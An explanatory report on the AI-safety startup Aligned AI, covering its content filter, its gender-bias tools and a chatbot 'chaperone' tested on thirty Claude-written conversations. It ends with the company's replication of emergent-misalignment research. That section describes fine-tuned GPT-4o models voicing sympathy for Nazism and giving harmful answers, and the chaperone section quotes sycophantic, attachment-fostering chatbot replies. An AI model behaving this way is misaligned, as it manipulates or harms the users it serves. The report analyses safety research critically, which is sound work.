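OpenAI's very low score on the Jigsaw challenge may reflect a difference in definitions. OpenAI designed its tool to detect sexual, hateful and violent content and content that promotes self-harm. If the Jigsaw examples included ordinary rudeness, the tool would have missed much of it. Aligned AI would also have had an advantage if it had trained its filter on examples from the challenge. The result on OpenAI's own data is therefore more impressive, although the gap is smaller. If those scores measure accuracy, Aligned AI's filter made a third as many mistakes as OpenAI's.

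Most of the company's methods were proprietary, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the filter used concept extrapolation. Gorman said the company's central aim was to give AI systems a more robust understanding of concepts. Language models seemed to have many human concepts, she said, but these were "very fragile", which was why people could so easily trick a new chatbot into misbehaving. This is Armstrong's original diagnosis applied to chatbots. To show that the filter solved the problem, the company would have had to test it on kinds of toxic text that were missing from its training data, and the two scores don't show whether it ran such a test.

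Larger companies have since made it easier to define unacceptable content in words. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models that classify text according to a written policy. In an internal test of accuracy across several policies, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5-thinking, a much bigger general model, scored 43.2%. Those scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but a customer with such a model can respond to an unforeseen case by rewriting the policy instead of buying a new filter.

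### Measuring and reducing gender bias

The company's prize-winning bias tools are faAIr, which measures gender bias in a language model, and EquitAI, which reduces it. In their slides *Measuring and removing bias in AI*, Gorman and Armstrong treat bias as a contrast between outputs, found by changing the gender in a piece of text and seeing how much the model's answer changes. A model might, for example, be much more likely to add "the workplace" to "Women don't belong in" than to "Men don't belong in". Some contrasts are legitimate, since a model should suggest different names for a girl and a boy, and faAIr is meant to allow for these.

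In one example from the slides, a doctor yelled at a nurse "because she was late". Asked who was late, the model assigns 85% probability to the nurse and 10% to the doctor. When "she" is changed to "he", it assigns 5% to the nurse and 90% to the doctor.

How much of that change is bias depends on how bias is defined. Suppose that 90% of nurses and half of doctors are women, and that nurses and doctors are equally likely to be late. A statistician would give the nurse a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, after reading "she", and 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, after reading "he". The statistician's answers differ by 47 percentage points and the model's by 80. Someone who wants accurate guesses might count only the excess as bias, while someone who thinks a model shouldn't infer a person's job from their gender would count all of it.

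The model's outputs cannot settle this disagreement. Armstrong proposed that an AI should notice such ambiguities and ask about them, but with faAIr, people have to decide for themselves which differences are legitimate.

To demonstrate EquitAI, Gorman and Armstrong show its stories beside those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In GPT-3.5's thriller, a criminal blackmails Professor Julia, who has failed to get tenure, and the police save her. In EquitAI's version, she travels to the Middle East and investigates a dangerous cult. The princess in GPT-3.5's bedtime story looks after a baby dragon, while the one in EquitAI's bravely meets a giant dragon.

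The heroines become more active, but the company's own definition of bias requires a comparison between genders. The slides contain no stories about men, so they don't show whether GPT-3.5 would have given a male professor the same blackmailer and the same rescue. They also don't explain how EquitAI changes the output.

Gorman and Armstrong wanted to extend the method to race and to image generators. They said they would first have to measure whatever they wanted to remove. People would therefore have to work out what bias means in each new area, which concept extrapolation was supposed to help with.

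### A chaperone for chatbots

In December 2022, Aligned AI published a tool in which a second language model reads each prompt and blocks it if it looks unsafe. The company's chaperone applies the same idea to whole conversations, including the chatbot's replies. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman designed it to look for parasocial relationships, as described in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (2025).

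A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment. The term dates from the 1950s, when it described the closeness audiences felt to performers they had never met. A chatbot user can feel friendship or love for a program that can't return it. Rath and colleagues were responding to reports that such attachments had harmed adults and children, and that some people had died.

The chaperone needs no special training. It works as follows:

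1. After every message, whether from the user or the chatbot, a program sends the whole conversation so far to an existing language model and asks whether it shows a parasocial relationship.
2. The program asks five times and counts the positive answers, because the model may answer differently each time.
3. If there are enough positive answers, the program blocks the message. It can then end the conversation or have a model rewrite the chatbot's reply.

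Rath and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and required all five answers to be positive. They reasoned that a false alarm spoils a harmless conversation, while a miss only delays detection until the next message.

They tested the chaperone on thirty conversations that Claude had written for them. In ten, the user and the chatbot developed a parasocial relationship. In another ten, the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it flattered the user or agreed too readily, but no such relationship developed. The last ten had neither problem. Each conversation contained ten messages from the user and ten from the chatbot. In a footnote, Rath and colleagues note that Claude seemed more willing to write bad behaviour for a chatbot called GPT5 than for one called Claude.

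The table shows how many conversations the chaperone would have blocked with each of three voting rules.

| Positive answers needed | Parasocial (10) | Sycophantic only (10) | Neither (10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 | 80% |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 | 60% |

Under the unanimous rule, the chaperone blocked the parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages. It stopped six at a chatbot reply and four at a user message. It stopped one of those four at the opening message because the user called the chatbot the only source they still trusted.

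A strict rule helps because a long conversation gives the chaperone many chances to make a mistake. In the ten sycophantic conversations, a majority of the five answers were positive for only 14 of the 200 messages (7%). But one such message is enough to block a conversation, so the majority rule blocked six of the ten.

### How much the thirty conversations can show

With so few conversations, a perfect score is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If the twenty harmless conversations had been a random sample of real ones, a chaperone that wrongly blocked 14% would have had about a 5% chance of blocking none of them. Similarly, one that missed 26% of parasocial conversations would have had about a 5% chance of catching all ten.

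The conversations were not a random sample, because Claude wrote them to order. Claude also judged them, so the test mostly shows that it can identify the parasocial conversations it writes on request. Rath and colleagues list the synthetic conversations and the single family of evaluators among the study's limitations. Asking the same model five times reduces the randomness in its answers, but if its interpretation of the concept is wrong, all five answers may be wrong in the same way.

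The parasocial conversations were also easy to recognise. In one, the user mentions a panic attack and the chatbot begins its reply, "I'm here, my love! Focus on me, only me." Rath and colleagues wanted a chaperone because real attachments often develop gradually and in private. A test of gradual attachment would need conversations that start harmless, and human judges to mark where they stop being harmless. Even then, the chaperone would miss a lonely person who spends six hours a day in polite conversation with a chatbot, since the text might contain no sign of attachment.

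The test's design has a gap like the one in the HappyFaces training data. Conversations can be parasocial, sycophantic, both or neither, but the test had no separate group for parasocial conversations without sycophancy, such as those in which a user clings to a cold or critical chatbot. In eight of the ten parasocial conversations, the chatbot's first reply flatters the user. The sycophantic group shows that Claude wasn't responding to just any flattery, but Claude may have been responding partly to extreme flattery.

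Rath and colleagues did not test what should happen after the chaperone raises an alarm, but they did have Claude rewrite the chatbot's first reply in each parasocial conversation. Most of the new versions are calmer and more useful. The person with the panic attack gets breathing exercises and a suggestion to call a crisis line if the symptoms persist. But a student who is frightened of an exam is told that they have prepared and know enough to succeed, which the chatbot cannot know. Rewriting seems much safer than ending the conversation, which could leave someone in distress with no reply.

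The chaperone uses about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot. As a rough calculation, if all twenty messages are the same length, the chatbot reads 100 message-lengths of text over the conversation and writes ten. The chaperone reads the first message, then the first two, and so on up to all twenty, for a total of 210 message-lengths. It does this five times, which brings the total to 1,050, or 9.5 times the chatbot's 110.

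Rath and colleagues point out that the program could stop asking after the first negative answer, since that rules out a unanimous vote. In a harmless conversation this would usually mean one reading per message, so the chaperone would process about twice as much text as the chatbot. They also suggest using smaller models, which had worked for screening prompts.

The paper's abstract calls the results "preliminary evidence", which is fair, but its title claims far more. The experiment shows that a good language model can tell blatant examples of attachment from blatant examples of flattery, which makes a trial with real conversations worthwhile.

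### Borrowed concepts

The chaperone relies on Claude's existing grasp of what a parasocial relationship is, which comes from human writing and Anthropic's training. It doesn't use concept extrapolation, since it neither generates alternative definitions of the term nor asks a person which one they meant. The company's prompt screener also relies on an existing model's judgement.

This is sensible engineering. In 2022 Armstrong expected that an AI with a good model of the world would easily find the extensions people care about, and language models have made that expectation look much more reasonable. A developer can now describe a fairly subtle concept in a sentence and get useful judgements about it without collecting labelled examples, so a product like the chaperone has much less need for an algorithm like ACE.

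It also changes what Aligned AI has to sell. The founders had planned to supply a method to everybody, including the leading labs. For the chaperone, a leading lab supplied the concept, and Aligned AI supplied the question, the voting rule and a program to connect them. A competent developer could build the same thing from the paper in a few days, and Anthropic or OpenAI could build it into their own chatbots.

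Gorman's remark about fragile concepts applies to the evaluator as much as to the chatbot, because borrowing a concept doesn't make it robust. Armstrong's procedure would treat disagreement as a warning that a concept had become ambiguous. The chaperone's five answers contained some of these warnings. In the sycophantic conversations, 84 of the 200 messages got at least one positive answer but never all five, compared with 10 of 200 in the conversations with neither problem. The unanimous rule treats a split vote the same as five negative answers. A chaperone closer to the original proposal could show a few split cases to a person and ask whether flattery of that kind should count.

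The comparison is limited because the five answers come from one model and differ by chance, whereas ACE trains its classifiers to learn different features. But it suggests that concept extrapolation could still be useful to a company that starts with a language model's concepts. The research also continued, with Aligned AI partly funding the 2025 paper on ACE.

### Emergent misalignment as lowered inhibitions

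Language models sometimes generalise from their training in ways their trainers didn't expect. In February 2025, researchers reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small dataset of insecure computer code. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the research, Evans (2025) said that the fine-tuned models expressed sympathy for Nazism, among other things.

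Armstrong and Gorman were excited by the result at first, because if a single feature inside the model controlled all this bad behaviour, researchers could use it to measure alignment and perhaps improve it. After repeating the fine-tuning, they came to a different view, which they explained in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*.

Their model's answers were odd but often harmless. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it replied that it would make kindness mandatory and set up "empathy centers". When a user described herself as a very Muslim woman and asked about God, it answered as though it were a Muslim too. It also acted drunk on request, and sometimes produced no answer.

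Armstrong and Gorman thought this resembled an older language model that simply continued text. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to predict text, then trained it further to be polite, impartial and coherent. Armstrong and Gorman compared these added traits to a superego, Freud's term for the part of the mind that restrains the rest. They thought the later fine-tuning had damaged this superego, leaving the model uninhibited but not evil.

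They tested the idea by checking whether the fine-tuned model wrote more like a human. The prompts included questions about God from devout believers of five faiths, including Jedi, and a request to behave as if drunk. They collected 100 responses from each model and had the original GPT-4o estimate how likely a human was to have written them. It rated the fine-tuned model's answers as far more human. The difference was significant for every faith except Jedi.

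This is weak evidence for lowered inhibitions. Armstrong and Gorman note that GPT-4o writes lists very often and the fine-tuned model almost never does, so the judge may have been reacting to the format. An answer can also sound human and still be harmful, since people post plenty of hateful text online.

The test also had no control for fine-tuning in general. One of the original researchers raised this objection in the comments on *Go home GPT-4o, you're drunk*, a version of the same post. The original team had fine-tuned one comparison model on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Both became less coherent but did not show the same misalignment. The researcher suggested testing whether the misaligned insecure-code model sounded more human than these two. Armstrong and Gorman thought the suggestion worth looking into. They had already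 acknowledged that their account didn't neatly fit the secure-code model or another model that became misaligned after training on numbers with sinister associations.

The educational model is particularly hard to explain as a loss of inhibitions, because the code was just as insecure and only the reason for writing it had changed. The original examples fit at least two lessons, "write insecure code" and "harm the person you are helping". A legitimate reason removes the second and leaves the first, much like showing a classifier a lion in snow. This suggests that the fine-tuned model learned something about intentions.

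Other results support the same conclusion. Another member of the original team replied in the comments that the model's time-travel stories were perfectly coherent, but often praised Hitler or described murdering Albert Einstein. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used three new datasets to produce models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before. The effect therefore doesn't require incoherence. Evans also reported that the effect appears in models that haven't yet been trained on human preferences, the stage that supplies many of the inhibitions Armstrong and Gorman had in mind.

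Their post did correct one reader's assumption that the fine-tuned models were usually malevolent. The original team had said that the models often behaved normally. But as a general explanation, the idea of lowered inhibitions fits the later evidence poorly.

### The company since 2024

Fortune put Aligned AI on its list of 50 AI innovators in 2023, but the company has attracted much less public attention since. In May 2024, Companies House listed it as active, with a registered office in Thame, near Oxford. An active company still legally exists but may have no staff or customers.

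The latest accounts on the register at that point ran to 31 December 2022 and covered roughly the company's first year, before Kahn reported its angel round. The next accounts were due by 30 September 2024.

The company was still publishing in 2025. Aligned AI (2025) announced the chaperone on Bluesky in August, and in November it launched a podcast, *Demystifying Technology*, presented by its CEO, Rebecca Gorman. The first episode covered AI companions and "chatbot psychosis", both closely related to the chaperone research. In the second, Gorman argued that technology companies keep their models opaque to preserve an air of mystery and power.

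The third episode, Demystifying Technology's *Dear AI, We Don't Run on Algorithms*, came out on 18 November 2025. In it Gorman rejected the idea that AGI will inevitably dominate the future and argued that people can still decide how they want to live. In 2022 the founders had presented the company as a response to a threat to human existence. The two positions are compatible, because a danger can be both real and avoidable. But the podcast and the chaperone both deal with harms that chatbot users can suffer now.

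Searches found no sign of activity after that episode, no report that the company had closed, been sold or won a large customer, and no evidence of what it did in 2026. The number of staff is also unclear. Emma Rath wrote the chaperone paper with the founders, but the paper doesn't say whether she worked for the company.

Aligned AI's accounts for 2024 would normally have been due by the end of September 2025, and those for 2025 by the end of September 2026. They should give the average number of employees. But small British companies can leave sales out of their published accounts, so even a complete set might not show whether anyone bought the company's tools.
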